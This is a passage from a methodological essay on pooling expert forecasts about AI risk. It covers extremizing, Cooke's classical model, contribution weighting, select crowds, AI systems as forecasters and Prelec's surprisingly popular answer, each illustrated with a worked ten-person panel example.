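The guarantee also requires a form of diminishing returns, in which each expert's evidence adds less once the others' evidence is known. Osipov and Osipov's three-hypothesis example breaks that condition, because learning whether A is true reduces the expected squared error by 1/18, and then learning whether B is true reduces it by another 3/18. When the prior is one third and both experts say one half, it takes a factor of 4 to reach the correct 100%, and the recommended factor of 1.29 gives only 55%. Evidence about AI risk could easily break the condition too, if one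 expert knows that a dangerous capability exists and another knows that the safeguard against it has failed.

Sevilla (2021) applied the recommended factors to pooled log odds on 899 resolved Metaculus questions in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, giving recent forecasts more weight. The pooled odds had a Brier score of 0.116. Extremizing away from 50% improved it to 0.111, and extremizing away from 36%, the share of the questions that resolved "yes", improved it to 0.106. As Sevilla points out, nobody knew the 36% until the questions had resolved, although the share had been fairly stable over time. Neyman read a draft and cautioned that it was unclear what a "prior" means when pooling log odds, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that panels whose members agree closely need less extremizing, because they probably share more of their evidence.

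For the ten-person panel, where the eight know only what is public, 5% is a natural prior. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of 1.62 then moves the mean from 16% to about 23%, this time towards the dissenters. If the dissenters' test results are sound, 23% is still far short of 60%. Reaching 60% would take a factor of 5, the size of the panel divided by the number who saw the results. If the test questions leaked, 23% is further from the truth than 16%. The choice of prior determines which way the forecast moves, but it can't distinguish an informed minority from a merely confident one.

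Someone also has to supply the prior. Alex Mennen, replying to Sevilla, suggested using the pooled forecast from an earlier round of the same question. He also suggested asking well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, and who would agree not to research it much, then extremizing the specialists' forecast away from theirs. The XPT's medians show how much could depend on this choice. With a factor of 1.7, the AI experts' 3% becomes 0.27% if the neutral point is 50%, and about 12% if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%. The 12% would be hard to defend, since the superforecasters had spent months reading the experts' arguments and were far from uninformed. But 50% is also a poor neutral point, since nobody started from it when forecasting human extinction.

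## Giving specialists more weight

An organizer who suspects that the two dissenting specialists know more than the other eight forecasters can give their forecasts more weight. Giving the two specialists half of the total weight yields 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%, about twice the plain mean of 16%. Each specialist's forecast then counts four times as much as each of the others.

If the test results the specialists have seen are sound and the right probability is 60%, moving from 16% to 32.5% improves the expected Brier score from 0.43 to 0.32. If the test questions leaked and the right probability is 5%, the move worsens the score from 0.06 to 0.12. In this example, the best weight for the specialists equals the probability that the results are sound. The plain mean of 16% suits an organizer who puts that probability at 20%, and 32.5% suits one who puts it at 50%. In both cases, the organizer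 needs some evidence about how far to trust the two specialists.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, of Delft University of Technology, proposed in the 1980s testing experts on questions from their own field. Analysts have since used his "classical model" for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the steps.

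The organizer starts with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organizer knows or will soon learn. For example, the organizer might ask an AI panel what the best score by any system on a certain benchmark will be by the end of the year. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

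These numbers create four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares that the intervals actually catch s₁ to s₄. With M seed questions, the model calculates

2M × the sum of sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ) over the four intervals,

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. (The calculation uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation for ten questions.) A score near zero means that bad luck is an unlikely excuse.

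An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also calculates an information score. If rₖ is the share of the plausible range that interval k covers, the score is

the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the four intervals,

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

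An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions. Expert A's ranges are typically as wide as the 30-to-70 range, and B's and C's are half as wide.

| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50.1% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 49.7% |
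| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

B's narrower ranges make up for a lower calibration score. C's ranges are just as narrow, but six of the ten answers fell outside them when only one should have, so C gets almost no weight. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because it can vary a thousandfold between experts while information varies much less. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05.

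Small differences in calibration scores mean little, though. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges and differed in only four of their middle numbers. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the model counts a true answer equal to the middle number as falling below it.

The final step is to set a cut-off calibration score. Experts who score below it get no weight, although their answers still help set the plausible range. The software tries each expert's score as the cut-off and keeps the one whose pooled forecast does best on the seed questions. Sometimes only one expert is left with any weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them the best-scoring combination was the best expert alone. No other method so far can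 give all the weight to an informed minority, and this is also the riskiest part of the model.

The model then averages the experts' whole probability distributions, not their three numbers. If one expert's range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider nearly impossible. In a real example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' middle numbers averaged 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200, with or without weights.

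Across 570 such estimates, averaging the middle numbers typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from pooling the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from pooling them with Cooke's weights. Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and pooling the distributions. Cooke's weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

### Testing the weights against a plain average

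The questions that experts are hired to answer seldom resolve, so Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the seed questions. Each of their 33 studies had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, these weights beat equal weights in all but one study. But this test is too easy, because the weights had been chosen to fit those questions.

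They therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Its typical advantage, measured by the product of calibration and information, shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and weighting did better in 42.

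The advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the weighted forecasts scored lower than equal weights on calibration on the held-out questions (an average of 0.43 against 0.54), but much higher on information. Doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the range. This trade-off suits an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but is less attractive to someone who mainly fears an outcome outside the range, as is often the case with AI.

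The product of calibration and information is also Cooke's own measure, so it could favor his weights. Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier used a simpler measure and found that the weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions.

Other researchers got mixed results when they tested weighting by leaving out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this test is biased against weighting, and give the example of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, so they get equal weight. If the tester hides one tails, the remaining record has an extra heads, and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pool then gives tails a 32% chance, even though the hidden flip was tails. The argument seems right, but the example also shows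 how much one observation can change the weights.

Differences between experts are not all luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, which would have made little difference if the members were equally good. The real panels had far larger gaps between their best and worst members than the shuffled ones. Weighting experts by performance beat equal weighting by a factor of 2.1 on panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5, and by a factor of 1.2 on the others. In the San Diego study, whose best expert was poorly calibrated, the weighted forecast scored much better than the equal-weight one on the questions used to set the weights, but less than half as well on held-out questions.

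### How estimated weights can do harm

A simple calculation shows why a plain average is so hard to beat. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the better forecaster gets a weight of w, the expected squared error of the pooled forecast is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)² = 0.6 + 2.5(w − 0.6)².

The ideal weight on the more accurate forecaster is 60%, which gives an error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse, even though one forecaster's error variance is 50% larger than the other's. If the organizer estimates the weight from a short record, and the estimate is right on average but typically off by 20 percentage points, the expected error rises to 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.2² = 0.700, which is 12% worse than with equal weights. In this example, the estimated weight does better than equal weights only if it is typically within ten points of the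 ideal.

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) studied volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events. When they weighted 420 regular participants by their past scores, the weighted mean scored 77.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect, below the plain mean's 83.7.

One reason, they suggest, is that most of a crowd tends to be right or wrong together, so it is hard to tell from past scores who adds anything to the combined forecast. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so choosing easy ones would have raised a person's score.

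### Contribution weights

Budescu and Chen instead measure how much each person improved or worsened the crowd's average. For a yes-or-no question, they score the crowd as 100 minus 100 times its Brier score. A person's contribution is the crowd's score with that person minus its score without them, averaged over the questions they answered. Budescu and Chen give no weight to anyone with a negative contribution and weight everyone else in proportion to their contribution.

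In the ten-person panel, the crowd's forecast is 16%. It would be 11.1% without one of the dissenters and 17.2% without one of the other eight members.

| | Contribution if the event happens | Contribution if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two | +8.5 | −1.3 |
| Each of the eight | −2.0 | +0.4 |

A dissenter gains a lot by being right when the majority is wrong, and loses little in the reverse case. Suppose the panel has split this way on many past questions, and the events happened 60% of the time. The two forecasters in the minority would have an average contribution of about +4.5 and the eight in the majority about −1.1, so the method would drop the eight and forecast 60%. If the events happened 5% of the time, it would drop the two and forecast 5%. With enough similar past questions, this method can distinguish an informed minority from a merely confident one, which no average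 could do.

The method can also overshoot. If the events had happened 20% of the time, the two would still have a positive contribution and the eight a slightly negative one, so the method would again forecast 60%, even though the plain mean of 16% was nearly right. A positive contribution shows that a person improved the crowd's existing average, not that they would do better alone. Real panels split differently from one question to the next, which should make it less common for one group to get all the weight.

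On the 104 events, contribution weights scored 88.3 and closed 28% of the gap between the plain mean and a perfect score. Dropping forecasters with negative contributions and averaging the rest equally closed 17%, so more than half of the benefit came from choosing whom to include. Using only what was known at the time, the weights also beat the plain mean on 71 of 90 later events, though they did worse on questions about the economy.

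Weighting by past scores did better in another dataset. In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues compared the methods on two years of the geopolitical tournament, with four groups of forecasters each year. Past-score weights beat the plain mean in seven of the eight comparisons, and contribution weights beat both in all eight. Past-score weights may have done better here partly because each participant had answered at least 20 questions, compared with at least ten in the earlier study.

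### Small panels of top performers

An organizer can also average the forecasts of a handful of the best forecasters and ignore the rest. This requires only a rough ranking, and errors in the individual forecasts can still offset one another.

Budescu and Chen tested this method on economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2011, ranking the economists by their contributions in earlier years. For inflation, the plain mean scored 57.9, barely above the 57.2 from giving every outcome the same probability. The equal-weight average of the top six scored 62.6, while averages of fewer than three people scored below the plain mean. Budescu and Chen picked six after trying every size, so a future panel of six would probably gain somewhat less.

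For economic growth, neither the plain mean nor the contribution-weighted one beat equal probabilities. Weights can't extract knowledge that nobody has.

The tournament's superforecasters are the best-known panel of this kind. Each season, the project picked the top 2% of forecasters from a pool of thousands. Small elite groups beat larger ordinary ones in the surveys already described, and Atanasov and colleagues found that they also did so in prediction markets, where prices serve as the forecasts. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports the same result for fantasy soccer, in which players predict how real footballers will perform.

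Selecting the best few forecasters works less well in a small group. Jack Soll, who helped propose such "select crowds", says in the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the method is meant for groups of perhaps 30 to 100 people. A top five drawn from the ten-person panel would forecast 27% if it included both dissenters and 5% if it included neither.

### What a track record can justify for AI

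All of these methods need questions whose outcomes can be checked. Questions about AI that resolve within a year or two are easy to write, and they make good seed questions for other short-run forecasts, such as next year's benchmark scores or how many companies will use AI. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical study, on the same subject and in the same format as the real questions.

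Weighting experts by their past errors works better with a longer record. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) discusses algorithms that shift weight towards experts who have made smaller errors. One of them weights each expert by e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total error so far and η sets how quickly the weights shift. With M experts and T resolved questions, its average error exceeds the best expert's by at most an amount proportional to √(ln M / T), whatever the outcomes. Quadrupling the number of questions halves that limit. But if no questions resolve, the weights never change.

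Forecasters have no track record on human extinction from which to set weights. An organizer could use weights from short-run AI questions, but would have to assume that the same people are good at both. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another, and cite studies in which experts who did better on one format tended to do worse on another. Skill can differ even between closely related subjects. In Budescu and Chen's European data, 41% of the economists improved the crowd's forecast of either inflation or growth but not both. The results were more encouraging for their volunteers, whose contributions on politics, policy and military events were all positively correlated.

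Cooke's model also works best for quantities, such as a year or a score. Hanea and Nane note that testing experts on the probabilities of yes-or-no events takes many more seed questions. In the XPT, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risk, so weighting forecasters by that accuracy would hardly change the pooled forecast of extinction.

### Who counts as the specialist

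Credentials are a weak substitute for a relevant forecasting record. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) sorts the ways of identifying good forecasters into five categories, roughly from strongest to weakest: accuracy on resolved questions, agreement with other forecasters (which can be measured before questions resolve), habits such as frequent updating, tests of reasoning and personality, and expertise (knowledge of the subject and professional standing). The ranking is based on questions that resolve soon, where a careful outsider can look up most of what matters. A specialist's training could be more useful on kinds of questions that nobody has been able to practice.

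For AI risk, it is unclear which credentials should earn a forecaster more weight. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work but may have thought little about how a catastrophe would unfold. Safety researchers have studied that question, but many chose the subject because it worried them. Staff at AI laboratories see unreleased models, but their employers' value depends on what people believe about AI. Superforecasters have the best forecasting records, although they earned them on questions quite unlike this one.

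Staff at AI labs look most like an informed minority because they have evidence that others lack. That is a strong reason to give extra weight to their forecasts of what the next models will be able to do, and a weaker reason to give it to their forecasts of what society will do with those models. But access to secret information doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study in which teams of superforecasters were more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information.

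The estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on which specialists get more weight. Weighting the medians of the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters equally yields 1.7%, while weighting them by the number of people in each group yields 1.0%. By choosing the weights, an organizer could get any figure between the two medians, 0.38% and 3%, and nobody could show from the groups' records that the choice was wrong.

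Giving specialists more weight seems to matter much less for questions about AI's progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of 339 experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists over its first three rounds. The differences between them were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. The public differed more from the experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

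The experts still disagreed strongly as individuals. One question was about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, and only one had been solved at the time. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%. Since experts in different professions gave such similar answers overall, weighting by profession would probably have done little to favor either group.

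The similarity also casts some doubt on whether working in industry gives someone much better information. But LEAP's industry category is broad, and only a few people in it may have seen unreleased models. The leaders of the top laboratories, who had certainly seen such models, were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, much earlier than most of the panel, but they also had the most to gain from being believed.

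### The selection objection

The main objection to giving safety researchers extra weight is that people join the field because they already worry about AI. Suppose 1,000 researchers have seen the same evidence and differ only in temperament. Nine hundred put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and 100 put it at 20%. Half of the worried group go into AI safety, along with nine of the others. The field then has 59 members and a median forecast of 20%. An organizer who saw only the field's agreement might assume that its members know something the other 941 do not, even though all 1,000 have seen the same evidence.

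We would see the same numbers if the 100 had read a sound argument that the other 900 had not. The field would then be an informed minority whose members joined because of what they knew. So selection makes the field's agreement much weaker evidence than it looks, but it doesn't show that the field is wrong.

People who think the risk is negligible rarely spend a career studying it, so the field gets less input from its best critics. Selection may also affect who builds AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may refuse to help build it, leaving AI laboratories and the rest of machine learning with people who are less worried than they would otherwise have. An organizer who discounts safety researchers' forecasts because of selection should also discount the low risk estimates of people who build AI.

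Surveys of a whole profession avoid part of the problem. For the 2023 survey described earlier, AI Impacts invited everyone it could contact who had published at six leading AI venues, and the invitation did not mention risk, according to its *FAQ*. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. The median probability given for extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, both overall and among respondents who had thought only a little or hardly at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. About 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the subject, too few to have produced the 5% median on their own.

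The survey certainly still has some bias from who responded. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who avoided it because of their opinions, and a very small informal poll suggested that such people might make up about a tenth of those who didn't reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result.

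The survey results therefore contradict the claim that only people drawn to AI safety take the risk seriously, but they don't show that safety researchers know more than their colleagues. If thinking about the subject had uncovered strong evidence of danger, we might expect the people who had thought least about it to give a lower median estimate than the whole group, but they didn't. In the 2025 survey of AI experts described earlier, however, those least familiar with the arguments were less concerned, so the evidence is mixed.

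Data on how specialists changed their minds would be more informative than either survey. If a skeptic became worried after working on the problem, or a worried researcher became calm, the new view can't be why that person entered the field. If most changes went in one direction, that would be a better reason than the field's current median to give specialists extra weight. The evidence would still be imperfect, because people also adopt their colleagues' views.

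### AI systems as panel members

There is now a strong case for giving AI forecasters some weight on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that resolve after the systems have answered. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically tied with the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgment about one-off events.

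The institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. But an organizer doesn't need to know exactly who is more accurate. These systems can answer hundreds of seed questions at little cost and build up a much longer record than most human experts, and the organizer can weight them by that record as it would any other forecaster.

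However, the number of AI systems that agree should carry little weight. Many systems learn from similar text and search the same public sources, so they probably make many of the same errors. If ten systems joined the ten-person panel and all said 5%, the mean would fall from 16% to 10.5%, even though they had added no evidence that the eight lacked. Counting the ten systems as one member would lower the mean only to 15%.

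ForecastBench gives no reason to trust these systems' forecasts of extinction, where they have no more of a track record than people do. On that question, they may be more useful for supplying the prior that careful extremizing needs. A well-calibrated system that has read only public material could estimate what the public evidence supports, and the organizer could then see how far the specialists' forecasts differ from that estimate.

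## The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy requires past questions, and for many questions about advanced AI there are none. Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the question at hand. Each panel member votes for an answer and predicts what share of the panel will vote for each answer. The organizer averages the predictions and picks the answer that got more votes than predicted, even if most of the panel voted for another. Prelec and colleagues call this the surprisingly popular answer.

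One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania, so they vote "yes" and expect almost everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg vote "no", but many of them can guess how common the mistake is. Both groups therefore predict a lot of "yes" votes, and the actual number is lower than predicted.

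In the model described earlier, the "yes" clue reaches 20 people in 21 if Philadelphia is the capital and two thirds of them if it isn't. Someone who votes "yes" is 67% sure, so they expect the share of "yes" votes to be

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 85.7%.

Someone who votes "no" gives "yes" a probability of only 1/6, and expects

1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71.4%.

The same calculation gives much lower predictions for Columbia, the real capital of South Carolina, because few people would have the "yes" clue if Columbia were not the capital.

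| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes predicted by those who vote "yes" | 85.7% | 50% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by those who vote "no" | 71.4% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81.0% | 41.7% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

A method that uses only votes and confidence can't answer both questions correctly, because the votes and confidence are the same for each question. Weighting the votes by confidence gives "yes" both times, by 2/3 × 67% = 0.44 to 1/3 × 83% = 0.28, and choosing the answer with the most confident supporters gives "no" both times. The predictions help the organizer estimate how many people would have voted the same way if the answer were false, which can't be learned from a person's confidence.

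### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

Prelec and colleagues prove that the method always finds the correct answer to a two-answer question if the panel is very large, at least some people vote for the wrong answer, and four premises hold:

1. Everyone starts from the same probability for each answer, based on the public evidence.
2. Each person then receives a private clue. Once the true answer is fixed, the clues are independent, and everyone has the same chance of getting each one.
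3. Everyone knows how common each clue would be if either answer were true.
4. Everyone reasons by Bayes' rule and reports their vote and prediction honestly.

The surprisingly popular method doesn't assume that most people are right. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic defense of majority voting, assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) describe a case where that assumption fails. 80% of people get a certain clue if answer A is true, and 70% get it if B is true. If A and B start out equally likely, everyone who gets the clue votes for A, so the majority is wrong whenever B is true. But in that case the panel predicts, on average, that 74.9% will vote for A, and only 70% do, so the method picks B because it got more votes than predicted.

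To prove this, call the correct answer A. Let a₁ be the share of people who would vote for A if A were true, and a₂ the share who would vote for A if A were false. People vote for A when their clue makes it seem likely enough, so those who vote for A give it a higher probability than those who don't. Because they all started from the same prior, a vote for A is evidence for A, so a₁ is larger than a₂.

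Now take someone who gives A a probability of q. They predict that the share voting for A will be

qa₁ + (1 − q)a₂,

which is less than a₁ unless q is 1. The average prediction is therefore less than a₁ too, as long as anyone has doubts. Since A is in fact true, a₁ is the share who actually vote for it, so the correct answer gets more votes than the panel predicted.

The same algebra gives the size of the surprise. If q̄ is the average probability that the panel gives to the correct answer, its actual votes exceed the prediction by

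(1 − q̄)(a₁ − a₂).

For Philadelphia, this is 14.3 percentage points. In McCoy and Prelec's case, it is only 4.9 points, because people would vote nearly the same way whichever answer were true. Real people's predictions could easily be wrong by more than that.

The correct answer still wins if people reason sloppily, ignoring the answer they think less likely and predicting only the votes they would see if they were right. If everyone predicts an even split, the method returns the majority's answer. But it can fail if the people who know the answer assume that everyone else knows it too, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

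*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross et al., 2020) uses the example of whether Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles. It is, though most people think otherwise. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect 15% to agree with them, while the other 70% expect 90% to agree with them. The average prediction for the correct answer is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%, and the correct answer wins because its actual share of the vote, 30%, is higher than predicted. If the 30% had expected 90% of people to agree with them, the average prediction would have been 34%, and the wrong answer would have won.

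Future events pose another problem because the theorem covers questions that enough clues would settle, and today's evidence may not settle what will happen in five years. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking instead whether current evidence makes an event more likely than not. The correct answer can then be "yes" even if the event doesn't happen.

### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 two-answer questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

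| Subject | Panels | Questions | Compared with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 51 and 33 people at MIT, 32 at Princeton | 50 for each panel | 48% fewer errors |
| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 | 14% fewer errors |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 | More accurate |
| Is an artwork worth over $30,000? | 20 art professionals, 20 MIT students | 90 for each panel | More accurate for both panels |

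(For the last two subjects, "more accurate" refers to a measure that allows for correct answers by luck.)

The gain on state capitals partly reflects the choice of questions. Each statement named a state's largest city as its capital, which is false for 33 of the 50 states but often plausible. For the general-knowledge test, Prelec and colleagues used pilot surveys to choose questions that the majority would get wrong about half the time. A method that can overrule the majority has far more chances to help on such questions than on an ordinary set. Even so, the method gained little on the general-knowledge test, where the panel predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the questions.

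McCoy (2018) found in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, that majority voting on state capitals got some of the same states wrong in all three panels. The surprisingly popular answer also got a few states wrong in each panel, but they varied between panels. This suggests that the method removed a shared misconception and left mostly random error.

The art experiment is the closest to forecasting a rare event. Expensive works are rare, so a sensible person who doesn't recognize a piece guesses that it is cheap. When everyone does this, the vote counts the same background fact once per person, which is the shared-information problem again. The average professional had a 30% chance of judging a $100,000 work to be worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from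 50% to about 25%.

There is a little less evidence that the surprisingly popular answer beats confidence-weighted voting, because only the second MIT capitals panel, the online workers and the dermatologists said how sure they were. Those three studies had 210 questions in total. On these, McCoy's thesis reports that choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.1% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. (The original article gives 24.2% on 290 questions, but the three studies had only 210.) The advantage over picking the answer with the most confident supporters was similar in size but not statistically significant.

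Prelec and colleagues also proved a version for questions with more than two answers, but it needs people to predict the share of votes for every answer. Rankings have too many possible orders for that, so Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* They asked 720 online workers to rank four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. Participants also predicted which option or ranking would be most common among the others, without giving percentages. Hosseini and colleagues then compared the options two at a time. When participants gave full rankings for both their own answer and their prediction, the method identified the top option more often than six standard voting rules. Leaving out percentages makes the task easier for a panel that dislikes them, but the questions again had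 answers that some participants could already know.

### Sports and elections

The method has produced much smaller gains in forecasts of real events. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) asked 100 online workers each week to predict the winners of American football games. Over the season's 256 games, they applied the method to those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, 18 people in a typical week. They first reported 174 correct picks, just ahead of the 172.5 from a majority vote of the same people (a tie counts as half). After another researcher, Marcellin Martinie, alerted them to errors caused by a coding mistake, their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the majority vote.

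The method can overrule a large majority when an answer is only slightly more popular than expected. In one game, only 22% of the fans picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the panel had expected 20%, so the method picked the Browns, who lost.

In the corrected results, the method and the majority vote differed on up to 80 games, depending on how one treats ties. Each was right in about half of them, so the method's picks were no better than the majority's. When the two agreed, they were right about three quarters of the time. The predictions therefore did help to identify games where the majority was unreliable, although many of these were probably close votes anyway.

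Rutchick and colleagues ran three more tests, registering their plans in advance. They also quizzed participants on the subject to identify knowledgeable people without relying on self-ratings. The table includes predictions from a statistical model from the website FiveThirtyEight.

| Events and panel | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
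| The same games, students with high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The same races, workers with perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Across the three knowledgeable panels, the method got 534 of 791 events right and majority voting got 521.5. The method made about 5% fewer errors, compared with 21% fewer in the original experiments. It did better each time, but the gain is small enough that luck could explain it.

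The difference probably arises because some people know that Harrisburg is the capital, whereas nobody knows who will win Sunday's game. If fans mostly see the same injury reports and past results, no group has much private evidence for the method to use. FiveThirtyEight's model used public data and beat every panel. Forecasts of next year's AI benchmark scores may have the same limitation, unless some panelists have seen unreleased systems.

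### The ten people vote

In the ten-person example, the organizer could ask whether AI is more likely than not to pass the threshold by the stated date. The eight who forecast 5% vote "no" and the two who forecast 60% vote "yes". Say that the eight expect 5% of the votes to be "yes" and the two expect 15%. The average prediction is

(8 × 5% + 2 × 15%)/10 = 7%,

and 20% of the panel vote "yes", so "yes" wins.

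If the two have seen sound test results, this verdict is right, and the organizer has reached it without knowing who saw what or how accurate anyone has been before. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, the right forecast is 5% and the verdict is wrong. The organizer can't tell from the votes and predictions which case is true, because they are the same in both.

The third premise fails when the test questions have leaked. The eight don't know that misleading results are going around, so they don't allow for the votes those results will produce. If all ten had known that leaked tests would impress a quarter of any such panel even when the threshold was far off, they would have predicted that more than 25% would vote "yes". Two "yes" votes out of ten would then have been fewer than predicted, so "no" would have won. The method assumes that the whole panel has allowed for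 every way people can be misled.

McCoy describes another version of the problem, in which a secret sect's leader tells its members that the world will end tomorrow. If a pollster asked everyone on Earth whether it will, the members would vote "yes". Hardly anyone else would have expected those votes, so "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer. McCoy suggests that outsiders may be wrong about how often such sects appear, or that members and outsiders may start from different priors.

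Expecting to be in the minority is evidence that someone knows what other people think. It is good evidence about the question itself only when there is a tempting mistake that informed people can recognize and uninformed people can't. The Philadelphia example fits this description well. In football, by contrast, anyone who picks the Browns over the Steelers knows most people will disagree, because everyone knows which team is the favorite. Believers in fringe theories also usually know they are outnumbered.

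Even in the original experiments, people with the correct answer often didn't expect to be outnumbered. Across the three capitals panels, those who called a statement false expected 49% of the panel to call it true, while those who called it true expected 73%. The method worked because people who answered "true" predicted so much agreement.

Small panels are another problem. The theorem assumes an infinite panel, but in a panel of ten, a single "yes" vote is 10% of the total. If the average prediction is 7%, that one vote makes "yes" the surprisingly popular answer. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of voting "yes" through carelessness. At least one of the ten will do so about 40% of the time, and each time the method will select "yes", even if everyone else voted "no".

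A dissenter can also cheat by predicting fewer votes for their own side than they expect, which makes those votes look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards honest answers.

### Different starting beliefs about AI risk

The first premise, a shared prior, may be roughly true for questions about state capitals, but it is doubtful for whether AI will cause a catastrophe. If the XPT's participants had differed only in the evidence they had seen, four months of discussion should have brought them closer together. Some may have held evidence they couldn't disclose, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

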